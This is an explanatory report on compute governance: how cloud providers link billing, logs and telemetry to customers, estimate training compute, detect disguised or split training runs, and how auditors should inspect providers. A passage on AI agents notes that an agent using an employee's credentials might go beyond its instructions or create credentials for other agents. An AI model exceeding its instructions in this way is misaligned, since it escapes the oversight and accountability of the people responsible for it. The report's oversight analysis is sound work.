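Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the provider makes them itself. Larkfield could lie about its address, but it could not make the billing system count 512 chips when it had rented 1,024. However, bills reveal little about how the chips were used, since a chip costs the same per hour whether it trains a model or renders a film.

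Readings from individual servers give more detail about the work than bills do. Heim and colleagues found that existing tools can collect these readings and that some providers do, but did not report how many. A rule that depended on the readings would therefore require new routines at an unknown share of providers, which a rule based on bills would almost entirely avoid.

### A log entry and the chain behind it

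In the administrative log, the entry for Larkfield's order on 3 March might look like this (the values are illustrative):

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Account | 4471-0932 |
| Credential | Staff sign-in of M. Osei |
| Source address | 203.0.113.24 |
| Command | Start servers |
| Details | 128 servers, eight H100 chips each |
| Result | Accepted; machines 20817 to 20944 |

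The company's name appears nowhere in the entry. To get from the machines to a responsible company, and from there to the work, the provider has to join several records:

- **Customer to account.** The identity file lists account 4471-0932 as Larkfield's and names the owners.
- **Account to credential.** The account's access list shows whose sign-in it was and what that person was allowed to do.
- **Credential to machine.** The administrative log shows which machines the sign-in started and stopped.
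- **Machine to job.** Only Larkfield has a full record of this, because it runs its own scheduling software on the rented servers. The provider has telemetry.

Each connection is temporary. Machine 20817 may have served a different customer on 2 March, and Osei may leave the company in April. All the records therefore need start and end times from synchronized clocks.

Identity files and administrative logs also need to be kept for similar lengths of time. If a provider kept identity files for two years after an account closed but deleted the administrative logs after a few months, investigators of a later incident could identify the customer but would have no record of what it had rented.

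### Detecting changes to a log

A log is poor evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. Amazon Web Services (AWS) records administrative commands with a service called CloudTrail. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how hashes and digital signatures protect these logs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

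Once an hour, CloudTrail writes a digest file and signs it with a private key. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the digest lists the log files delivered in the past hour, the hash of each, and the signature of the previous digest. Only the holder of the private key can produce the new digest's signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Suppose someone deletes the log file containing Larkfield's 09:14 command to hide it. The next digest still lists the missing file. If they delete that digest too, the following one still contains its signature, so the deletion can be detected. To hide the deletion, they would have to rewrite and re-sign every later digest, which requires the private key.

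An auditor can do the check without Amazon's own tool. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains how to find the public key for the period, verify the digest's signature, recompute the hash of each listed log file and compare it with the hash recorded in the digest.

For governance, one weakness of this arrangement is that the customer controls it. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* explains that integrity validation is on by default when a customer sets up log delivery through the web console, but it is optional. CloudTrail delivers the files to the customer's own storage, so they last only as long as the customer keeps them. Validation would expose a deletion but not restore what was lost. Another weakness is that the AWS command-line tool validates only the log files that a digest lists, so it cannot reveal a command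 that never reached a log file.

Most seriously, the signatures do not protect against a dishonest provider, which could write a false entry and sign it as usual. Heim and colleagues warn that the provider and the AI developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same firm or close partners. A regulator could reduce the risk by having providers deposit each digest with an outside body as soon as they create it, so that later changes would conflict with the deposited copy. Inspectors would still have to compare the logs with the hardware to catch entries that were false from the start.

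### Where the link to the customer breaks

**Shared credentials.** If ten Larkfield engineers use one key, the log shows the key but not which of them used it. This hardly affects the count of Larkfield's compute use, because all of it is recorded under the company's account. It matters when the provider suspects theft, because a thief's sign-in with that key looks the same as an engineer's.

Suppose a reseller rents 1,024 chips from a cloud provider for a year and resells them to Larkfield for 60 days. The provider's log might contain one command to start the machines in January and one to stop them in December. Larkfield's two months appear only in the reseller's records. Joining the two sets of records would require the reseller to record machine numbers and times in a form that matches the provider's.

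Cloud providers usually run management software on each server, beneath the customer's programs. Some customers instead rent the bare machine, known as bare-metal rental, and control all its software. Any reading the provider gets from inside the server has then passed through software the customer controls. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider still controls the network. It also knows which machines it assigned and for how long, and it can measure their power use from outside. The provider can therefore still count chip-hours, and bare-metal rental mainly weakens the evidence about what the chips were doing.

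**AI agents.** An agent is software that uses an AI model to choose its own next steps, including which commands to give a cloud account. If Larkfield lets an agent run its experiments with Osei's sign-in, the log will show that Osei started 16 more servers, whether she typed the command, approved it or didn't know about it. The log also won't distinguish between several agents using her sign-in. It doesn't identify the model behind an agent either, and Heim and colleagues judged that providers largely cannot verify which model a customer is running without seeing the customer's code or data.

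A separate credential for each agent would fix much of this, particularly if it had an expiry date, a spending limit and a named employee responsible for it. It is harder when an agent can create credentials for other agents. The provider would then have to record which person or agent created each credential, so that an investigator could trace it back to a person. Larkfield would be answerable for the usage in any case, but the extra detail helps to establish whether the company ordered a training run, an employee ran it in secret, or an agent went beyond its instructions.

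### Estimating the amount of computing

Compute accounting converts machine records into an estimated number of arithmetic operations. AI developers measure training runs by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

The provider gets the number of chips and the time they were used from its bills, and their peak speed from the manufacturer. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100 per cent in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

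Larkfield rented 1,024 H100s for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. On 16-bit numbers an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, half its speed on 8-bit numbers. If utilisation was 40 per cent, the total is:

1,024 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The bill does not reveal the utilisation or the number format, and both affect the result a good deal:

| Assumed utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
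|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 40 per cent | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 per cent | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 × 10²⁴ |

The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest. Even so, the bill can settle some questions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield could have passed that figure on these machines only with 8-bit numbers and almost perfect utilisation, so the provider can be fairly confident that it did not. (Larkfield might, of course, have started from a model that it had partly trained elsewhere.)

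Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate theoretical, and contrast it with an empirical estimate, which uses measurements from the hardware. Counters on the chip record how many instructions it has executed, and the flow of data to and from its memory also indicates how much calculation took place. If the provider can't get these measurements from the chip, it can use the server's power draw, though power does not rise in proportion to work and the estimate needs calibrating for each type of device. Even precise measurements give only an upper limit for any one workload, because some operations may have belonged to other tasks.

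A customer can reach the same total in different ways. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the common approximation that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By this estimate, Larkfield could have used its 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train one model of 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. It could also have trained twenty small models, or answered users' questions for two months with a model it already had.

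The same formula shows how the remote access rule's threshold compares with the European one. Since TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, dividing the American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. Over a year of 31,536,000 seconds at 40 per cent utilisation:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 31,536,000 × 0.40 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A restricted company that stayed just below the American threshold for a year could therefore use 16-bit numbers to train a model just below the European threshold. With 8-bit numbers, the same hardware would perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that year and exceed the European threshold. At 16 bits, it would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's revoked AI order required developers to report a training run.

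Such conversions are sensitive to assumptions that authors often leave out. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. With the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the formula gives only about 38,000, so they presumably assumed a lower speed per chip. A regulator that set a threshold in operations would have to publish the speed, number format and utilisation that providers should use. Otherwise, two providers could reach different answers about the same customer.

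### Inferring what kind of work it was

Workload classification means using bills and telemetry to infer what kind of task a machine is running. For governance, the most important distinction is between training a model and all other tasks, such as answering users with a finished model (inference), scientific simulation and graphics.

Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to have a recognisable pattern. They would keep tens of thousands of chips active at a fairly constant level, and the chips would exchange data with each other in regular patterns but have little traffic with the internet. In the process they sketch, the provider lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a leading model. It then gathers labelled examples of different workloads on those set-ups and uses them to design its tests. Customers who order such a set-up declare what they intend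 to run, and the provider checks this against the telemetry and follows up doubtful cases.

Seferis and Fist propose a simple test that compares each workload with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. The provider labels a workload "training" if it meets all three, "potentially training" if it meets one or two, and "non-training" if it meets none. An inspector may look more closely at workloads labeled "potentially training". If a customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts the declaration. The limits are crude enough that many weather simulations would count as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider missing a training run much worse than carrying out an unnecessary inspection.

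Researchers have also trained statistical classifiers on telemetry. In 2022, a group at MIT released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 workloads on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it reached 95 per cent accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures (neural network designs). Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would be as accurate on commercial clouds. Researchers had mostly generated the labelled examples by running the workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. The studies also covered few hardware configurations, and an error rate of 5 per cent might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. Seferis and Fist add that such datasets do not represent the training of leading models.

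A newer test deals with some of these problems. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second they read nine standard measurements, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. None of these measurements reveals the customer's AI model or its data. Reading them does not noticeably slow the customer's work, whereas an earlier method that used detailed profiling added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time.

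The resulting classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate at telling whether a chip was training a model. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else as training. Accuracy on undisguised workloads was at least 99.4 per cent even when Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a GPU model they had left out of the examples it learned from.

The researchers also tried to fool the classifier by disguising training as other work in 20 general ways over five rounds, retraining it after each round. It then recognised every disguise it had seen before. When they tested it on new disguises by withholding one family at a time from its training, accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent. Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to detect because of the traffic between them, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. The classifier did worst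 against an evader who had studied its inner workings, detecting between 43 and 87 per cent of such attempts when the method was new to it.

Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, which can help a monitor tell them apart. Both run data forward through the model, but training also works backward to calculate how to adjust the model, and this backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. An evader can spread the energy use over more time or mix training with other work, but then the training takes longer or costs more. Heim and colleagues point out that for a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the lost efficiency might make many disguises too expensive.

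These results do not yet show that the classifier would work in a large data centre. The runs used about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of roughly five minutes on one chip, and none used more than eight chips. Larkfield's job would use 1,024 chips for two months. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their categories of training, although it could be hard to classify because it alternates between inference, when the model generates many answers, and training, when it learns from their scores. The classifier would also need new examples as training methods changed.

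The accuracy figures also hold only if the readings are true. In an ordinary rental, the customer controls its own programs but not the machine underneath, so the provider can trust what it measures. If the provider or the owner of the hardware is the suspect, it could send an inspector false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari would require tamper-resistant hardware that signs each reading. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements of a chip's timing and memory behaviour that don't depend on trusted firmware. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses the inspector's own probe on the power supply of a single GPU, so the operator doesn't control the measurement. The experiment recorded 1,610 power traces, 680 of them from attempts at deception.

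### False alarms when reportable runs are rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when reportable workloads are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads in a month and the law requires reports on 20 of them. Its classifier has 95 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of the reportable workloads and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

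| | Reportable | Not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier raises an alarm | 19 | 499 |
| Classifier raises no alarm | 1 | 9,481 |

Only 19 of the 518 alarms are correct, fewer than one in 27. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the provider would catch nearly all 20 reportable workloads but would still get about 305 false alarms. In their experiment, 97.4 per cent of the alarms were correct. That figure depends on the mix of workloads they tested, in which 867 of the 1,404 runs were training.

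The actual situation would be worse than the table shows, because training a model is not in itself reportable. The 9,980 other workloads might include thousands of small, legitimate training jobs, and a classifier that identified training perfectly would flag them all.

Filtering by size first removes most of the false alarms. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 workloads used enough computing to be reportable, and that these include all 20 that are actually reportable. If the provider applies the Rahman and Tajdari classifier to those 200 alone, it can expect about 20 correct alarms and five or six false ones, few enough for a compliance team to telephone each customer. The size filter needs only billing data, so it seems sensible for providers to start there and use telemetry only for the large customers.

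Observing a job for longer also makes the verdict more reliable. The classifier judges 30-second stretches of telemetry, and a 60-day job contains 172,800 of them. The majority verdict would almost never be wrong if errors fell at random, but they probably cluster, which limits the benefit. An unusual simulation that resembles training for half a minute may well resemble it for two months. A provider can also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more real training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators looking for secret training to prefer a more sensitive setting and providers to prefer one that bothers fewer customers.

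### Work split between providers

A customer can avoid a limit on operations by splitting an order between providers, just as it can avoid one on chip-hours. If the law required a report at 10²⁴ FLOP and Larkfield divided its 2.1 × 10²⁴ equally among four providers, each would see about 5.3 × 10²³ and none would file one. Better measurement wouldn't help, because all four counts would be correct.

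Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold discourages customers from splitting their work across providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what existing models used, a customer training the next generation would have to spread its work over more than ten providers, and few providers have that much capacity. This works for customers at the front of the field, but a customer that wants to go slightly over the threshold needs only two or three providers.

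The alternative is for providers to pool their counts. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report every fairly large workload to each other or to a central body, identifying the customer by a common identifier instead of a legal name. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest that reporting start at 10²⁴, a hundredth of that. The central body would add up workloads that might be parts of one training run, either because one followed another or because they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. It would also check how fast customers were using compute, to catch any that had not yet reached the legal threshold but were on course to.

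They would set the rate limit low enough that nobody could finish a leading model below it in less than three or four years, by which time the field would have advanced. For a model of 10²⁶ operations and a period of three years, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Around 1,070 H100s or seven of Nvidia's GB200 racks reach that speed at their 16-bit peak. Larkfield's 1,024 chips would fall just short. A limit this low would bring many ordinary developers to the inspectors' attention. The running total has a similar drawback, because a company that trained twelve unrelated models of 10²⁵ operations in a year would look the same in the records as one that had split a single run of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

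Seferis and Fist argue for their method with scenarios rather than tests on providers' records. The method depends on several assumptions, including that fewer than ten providers can support the training of a leading model and that all of them take part. The common identifier matters at least as much, because if Larkfield opened its four accounts through four shell companies, the central body would see four small customers unless someone had traced their ownership.

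Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest using private set intersection to keep such sharing within antitrust law. This cryptographic technique shows two parties which entries appear on both their lists without disclosing the rest. Providers could use it to learn when a customer close to the threshold was also a heavy user at another provider. Listing customers at a lower level of compute use catches work split into smaller parts but exposes more ordinary customers to comparison.

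Heim and Egan also recommend that the Commerce Department collect totals of rented computing by region every six months. Information would flow only from companies to the government, which could ease the antitrust problem. A sudden rise in one country's orders just below the threshold might indicate splitting, though the totals could not identify the customer responsible.

New training methods could undermine the pooled count. Ordinary training needs such heavy traffic between chips that developers keep them close together, and Seferis and Fist use that traffic to recognise parts of the same run. They cite experiments that cut the traffic about 500-fold while training models of up to a billion parameters across four separate servers of eight H100s each. They think a leading model's traffic would still be detectable after such a reduction, and they doubt the methods will scale. *Does Distributed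 Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), by contrast, warns that developers could train leading models on dispersed hardware that escapes registration and monitoring. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently. In that case, they expect regulators may need attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it is running.

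## Inspecting a provider's records and configurations

A compute provider writes its own logs, bills and identity files, and it loses money whenever it turns a customer away. A regulator therefore needs someone other than the provider to check that the records are complete and accurate.

Banking has the closest published model for auditing a compute provider. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which American bank regulators coordinate, sets out in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* how an examiner tests a bank's identity checks under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). The examiner reads the bank's written programme, samples new accounts, checks each file against the programme, and judges whether the programme is adequate. An audit of a compute provider can follow the same order, with extra steps for the machines and logs.

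### Scope and written procedures

The auditor first decides which companies, sites, services and dates the audit covers. She asks for a chart of the provider's legal entities, a list of its data centres, a list of everything it rents out, and its contracts with resellers. She then checks these for omissions against outside evidence such as company registries and the provider's public price list. The provider might, for example, have left out a subsidiary that rents out bare-metal servers under another brand.

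An inspection with a narrow scope could miss transactions that the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal covered. The proposal's definition of IaaS included managed services and whole machines rented to one customer. The proposal also covered deals that would not look like rentals in the accounts. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and provides part of the investment as credits for its own computing infrastructure. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model covered by the proposal. An auditor would not find this customer by checking only paid invoices.

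For the remote access rule, the audit also has to cover any sites linked to the one under inspection. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. If an operator says it has done this, the auditor should ask for the network settings that keep the two apart. Morrison Foerster also notes that a controlled chip stays controlled when built into a foreign-made server, so the inventory has to include chips in servers of every make.

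Next, the auditor asks for the written identification programme, including every version in force during the audit period. According to FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a bank's programme must suit its size and type of business, form part of a board-approved compliance programme, and include procedures for customers the bank cannot verify. A compute provider's version should also state how much computing triggers a new check, how long the provider keeps its logs, and who may suspend a customer. It is a failure if a procedure is missing or if the provider wrote it after the events it was supposed to govern. The auditor can usually detect the latter from board minutes and file dates.

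### Proving the customer list complete

The auditor will choose files from the provider's customer list, so she first has to establish that nobody is missing from it. She should start with the hardware, because every hour of every chip's time was either allocated to a user or unallocated.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs (all figures in this example are illustrative). They can supply 240,000 GPU-hours a day. The auditor asks for the hardware register, the billing data, the records of which machines went to whom, the repair tickets and the records of the provider's own use. For one day they show:

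| Use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Customers with an identity file | 196,000 |
| The provider's own staff | 14,000 |
| Idle | 12,000 |
| Under repair | 6,000 |
| **Total in the records** | **228,000** |
| **Unexplained** | **12,000** |

The missing 12,000 GPU-hours equal 500 GPUs running for 24 hours. If these were H100s at 40 per cent utilisation on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, roughly half of Larkfield's total.

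The same gap would appear if all 10,000 GPUs dropped out of the records for 72 minutes each, so the auditor has to break the gap down by machine and hour. A small gap on every machine probably comes from restarts or lost log entries. If the same 500 machines are missing every day but are drawing power, the provider probably has an undisclosed customer.

Inspectors should also check the entries for idle machines and staff use, since a provider could hide a customer's use under either. They can compare the idle entries with power records, because a machine that drew nearly full power all night was not idle. For internal research, the provider should be able to name the project and the employees who worked on it.

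The reconciliation also depends on the figure of 10,000 GPUs being correct. If the provider owned 10,500 and registered 10,000, its records could balance while an undisclosed customer used the other 500. The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the provider, such as the chip supplier's delivery records. She can also choose racks at random and look for their GPUs' serial numbers in the register, then choose entries from the register and look for those GPUs in the racks. In the five countries where the remote access rule requires licences, the exporters' monthly reports on American-owned sites would provide another count.

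Electricity bills are a weaker check because extra cooling in a warm month could use as much power as the 500 extra GPUs. If a server with eight GPUs drew 10 kilowatts, those GPUs would add about 0.6 megawatts to a load of 12.5 megawatts.

Once the hardware total has been verified, the auditor matches accounts to identity files. Every account that used a machine should have a file or a recorded reason for not having one. Under the 2024 proposal, American ownership would have been a valid reason, so a foreign customer could have been listed but wrongly marked as exempt. The proposal required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American. The auditor should request the exempt accounts as well and test the evidence of ownership.

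### Sampling customer files

Under FFIEC's procedures, the examiner checks each file to confirm that the bank collected the required details before opening the account, verified them in time, resolved any doubts, kept a record of the documents and methods it used, and compared the name with government lists where the law required it. A compute auditor can use the same checks with a different deadline. Banks may verify a customer within a reasonable time after opening the account, but the 2024 proposal called for verification beforehand. For AI chips, the auditor should compare the date of verification with the date the customer first started a machine, and should count even a complete file as a failure if the provider finished it a month after that.

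How many files to read depends on how sure the auditor wants to be. If a share *p* of all files is defective, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all sound is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5 per cent and *n* at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent or more, fewer than one in 20 such samples would contain no failures. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 random files can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. The auditor would have to check many more files to show that the rate is below a lower threshold.

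| Failure rate to rule out | Random files needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent, an auditor needs to check 59 files if she will accept no failures, or 93 if she will accept one. She has to choose the number before she starts, because adding files until the result improves invalidates the calculation.

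Checking the files cannot reveal a customer who is missing from the list. The auditor could read every file and still not find the customer behind the 500 unexplained GPUs. The result describes only the customers that the provider chose to disclose, and a provider hiding one customer has good reason to keep the other files in order.

Even with a complete list of customers, random sampling is a poor way to find one bad customer. Suppose a provider has 4,000 customers and exactly one has forged its papers. A random sample of 299 would have a 7.5 per cent chance of including it. Suppose also that 20 of the customers rent most of the chips. A sample of 59 would probably include none of the 20, and a sample of 299 would include one or two on average. It therefore makes sense to read the files of all 20 and sample the other 3,980.

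The FFIEC similarly has bank examiners sample a cross-section of new accounts that includes accounts the bank considers higher-risk, accounts with incomplete verification and accounts that an agent opened on the bank's behalf. This is a good way to find problems, but files picked because they looked risky can't be used to calculate an overall failure rate. A compute auditor needs a random sample to estimate that rate and a separate targeted sample to examine suspicious cases.

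### Tracing work from the log to a person

A provider can have good identity files and still be unable to connect its customers to its machines, so the auditor picks machines and times at random and asks the provider who was using them. She should pick from the telemetry, because the bills leave out any use the provider didn't charge for.

If the auditor picks machine 20817 at 14:00 on 11 April, the provider should be able to produce the command that started the machine on 3 March, the sign-in M. Osei used to issue it, the account's access list as it stood that day, and Larkfield's identity file. The auditor also works in the opposite direction for some customers, tracing from the identity file to every machine the customer used, and compares the result with the customer's invoice. For an AI agent's credential, the provider should be able to name the employee responsible for it.

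The trail of records can break at any point. It may end at a key that ten people share, or the provider may have kept only the current access list, which no longer includes someone who left in April. The machine may also have drawn power when nobody was renting it.

An auditor's trail will often end at a reseller. When a bank relies on another institution's identity checks, FFIEC's examiner reads the contract and the other institution's annual certifications, confirms that a federal regulator supervises it, and samples the accounts opened this way. The examiner normally accepts the contract and certifications as sufficient unless there is reason to doubt them. This is probably too lenient for compute, because a foreign reseller may have no regulator checking its certifications. An auditor would need a contractual right to continue the trace in the reseller's records.

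The auditor can also check any reports on large training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would have required providers to report a covered run within 15 days, with an estimate of the operations used, the expected start and end dates, and the main type of AI chip. An auditor could compare all of these with the bills. If a provider had reported 5 × 10²³ operations for Larkfield's 60 days, that would mean the chips ran at less than 10 per cent of their 16-bit peak. This is possible, but unusual enough for the auditor to ask why Larkfield was paying for so much unused capacity.

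### Testing the configurations

The traces show whether the log was accurate for the sampled machines, but not whether an administrator could have deleted other entries. To check that, the auditor has to inspect the configurations, which are the settings that control what the provider's systems record and who can change the records.

| Setting | What the auditor requests or tries | What a failure looks like |
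|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can switch logging off | The logging settings, every change to them during the period, and a list of people who can make changes | One person can stop the log alone, or it stopped for six hours and nobody can say why |
| Who can edit or delete logs | The permissions on the log storage; an attempt to delete a test file | The engineers who run the machines can also erase the record of what they did |
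| Retention | The automatic deletion schedule; a log from the oldest date that should still exist | The log is missing or nobody can open it |
| Clock accuracy | The time source for each system; readings taken at the same moment from the log, billing and telemetry systems | The clocks differ by more than the time it takes to pass a machine to a new customer |
| Suspended accounts | A list of suspensions, and all activity on those accounts afterwards; sign-in attempts with a suspended test account | A password no longer works but an older key does, or the machines are still running |
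| Coverage | A short test job in every region and on every type of server | The job runs but leaves no log entry |

The history of each setting matters more than its value on the day of the visit, because a provider could correct every setting the night before. The auditor should also ask for the log of changes to the logging system and check that different people control that log and the system itself.

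Clock errors matter most when the event under investigation is short. If a provider passes a server to a new customer 60 seconds after the old one leaves, and the billing clock runs two minutes fast, the records will attribute the new customer's first minute to the old one. This would make no difference to an estimate of a 60-day training run, but if someone attacked a hospital from the server during that minute, the provider would give the police the old customer's name.

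Some tests are too risky to run on live systems. A deletion test that succeeds on a real log destroys evidence, so the auditor should use a test account with the same settings. She then has to compare its settings with those of a sample of real accounts, because the provider could otherwise secure only the test account.

The auditor also needs to check whether suspended customers have come back under other names. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to describe how they would stop foreign customers who failed verification from opening new accounts. An auditor can test this by comparing the payment cards, telephone numbers and IP addresses of suspended customers with those of customers who signed up later.

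### Repeating a past alert

Providers' monitoring systems raise alerts, for instance when a customer passes a computing threshold or starts signing in from a new country. The auditor picks several old alerts and asks for the case file, data and software version behind each one. Running the old data through that version should produce the same alert. If the provider has deleted the data or overwritten the software, nobody can check whether it handled the case properly.

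The auditor then checks what the staff did. The 2024 proposal listed suitable ways for providers with an approved abuse-prevention programme to respond to a warning sign, from contacting the customer to closing the account or notifying the police. The list also included deciding that no response was needed, so an auditor should accept a dismissed alert if the file records a reason. If staff closed 300 alerts within one minute, they were probably clearing a backlog without reading them.

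To find alerts that the software should have raised but did not, the auditor can feed the software telemetry from a known training run, since repeating old alerts cannot reveal them. She can also arrange with senior managers to open a test account that crosses the threshold, without telling the monitoring team. Under the proposal, each provider would already have described its tools for detecting large training runs, and these tests would show whether the tools worked as described.

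### Grading the findings

Banks get some leeway in the final judgement. FFIEC state that minor weaknesses and technical violations do not by themselves make a bank's programme inadequate. This is sensible for a bank with a million ordinary accounts, but it works less well for a compute provider whose largest customer may have a tenth of all the chips. A more suitable test would be how much computing a failure could hide. Applied to some illustrative findings, it might give these grades:

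| Finding | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone number for one small customer | Minor | The provider can still identify the customer |
| Three of 59 random files verified after the customer started machines | Serious | The true failure rate could be nearly 13 per cent |
| No verified owner for a customer with 1,000 GPUs | Critical | One customer could train a sizeable model anonymously |
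| One administrator can delete logs without trace | Critical | Every test that relied on the logs is in doubt |
| The same 500 GPUs unexplained every day | Critical | The customer list is probably incomplete |

An older edition of the FFIEC manual adds that the examiner should discuss the findings with the bank's managers, obtain a commitment to correct them, and keep working papers detailed enough to support the conclusions. In a compute audit, the working papers should be detailed enough for a second auditor to repeat each test. The provider should also receive a deadline for each correction, and the auditor should retest it afterwards rather than accept the provider's written assurance.

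### Inspection under the 2024 proposed rule

The results of an audit can depend heavily on who carries it out and what they can demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal relied mainly on the providers' own certifications. Every year, a provider would have described how it verified customers and detected large training runs, listed its foreign resellers, and reported how many customers it had and the number and locations of its foreign beneficial owners. It would also have attested that it had reviewed its programme, updated it for new services and threats, and counted the customers it failed to verify. A new provider would have had to file its first certification before giving any foreign customer an account.

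Commerce would then have decided which providers to assess, and when and how, based on its own view of the risk. It could have required any provider to submit its written programme within ten calendar days, notified the provider of shortcomings and set a deadline for a corrected version. It could also have carried out a follow-up assessment or requested an audit of the provider's processes.

As written, these powers are weaker than they sound. The paragraph titled "Government inspection" covers written programmes and does not mention customer files, logs or visits to data centres. The proposal also does not specify who would perform any audit Commerce requested, or which records the auditor could see. A provider with excellent written procedures could probably have passed a review of its documents even if its staff were careless in following them.

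The penalties would have given the certifications some force. Making false statements to the department would have been a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, Larkfield's rental would cost about $4.4 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be about $8.8 million. Wilful violations could have led to a $1 million fine and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. But penalties deter false statements only if someone is likely to discover them, which is why inspection matters.

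Providers could also have applied for an exemption from the identity rules by running an approved programme against abuse of their services. The text was inconsistent about what the exemption removed. One paragraph lifted the duties to identify customers and certify the programme, while another also lifted Commerce's routine compliance assessments. Exempt providers would still have sent annual updates on their programmes and reported large training runs, and Commerce could have revoked the exemption at any time.

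How practical inspections would be depends partly on the number of providers. Commerce estimated that the rule would affect about 25 core providers, or as many as 1,837 firms if every American telecommunications reseller also rents out computing. A modest team of inspectors could visit 25 companies a year, but it would have to choose which of 1,837 to visit.

### Bank examiners and export-control officers

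Bank examiners have the access that the 2024 proposal lacked. They read individual customer files and return regularly, so each examination can concentrate on accounts opened since the last one. The older FFIEC manual also requires a bank to have internal controls, independent testing, a named person in charge of compliance, and staff training. The examiner can therefore start from tests the bank has already commissioned. The main difficulty in copying this model is that a bank needs a government licence to operate and a compute provider ordinarily does not, so a regulator has less leverage over the provider between visits.

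Export-control officers work abroad, where bank-style supervision is hardest. BIS carries out two kinds of "end-use checks", pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications. For post-shipment verifications, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026), specialists study shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to find risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the recipient to confirm that the goods are there and being used properly. BIS completed 1,509 end-use checks in 62 countries in fiscal year 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export compliance common violations and potential penalties*. That is an average of about 24 per country, covering every kind of controlled product.

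A visit of this kind can confirm that a data centre in Johor still has the 1,000 GPUs it bought, which would be very useful for checking the hardware register. But the officer cannot tell who is renting a rack by looking at it, so she would also have to see the operator's customer records to enforce the remote access rule.

In a separate audit of checks meant to stop goods reaching Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found weaknesses in how BIS selected risky shipments, documented results, assigned final ratings and completed enforcement. A compute regulator could have the same trouble choosing where to inspect and following up on the results, and even a careful visit achieves little if either step fails.

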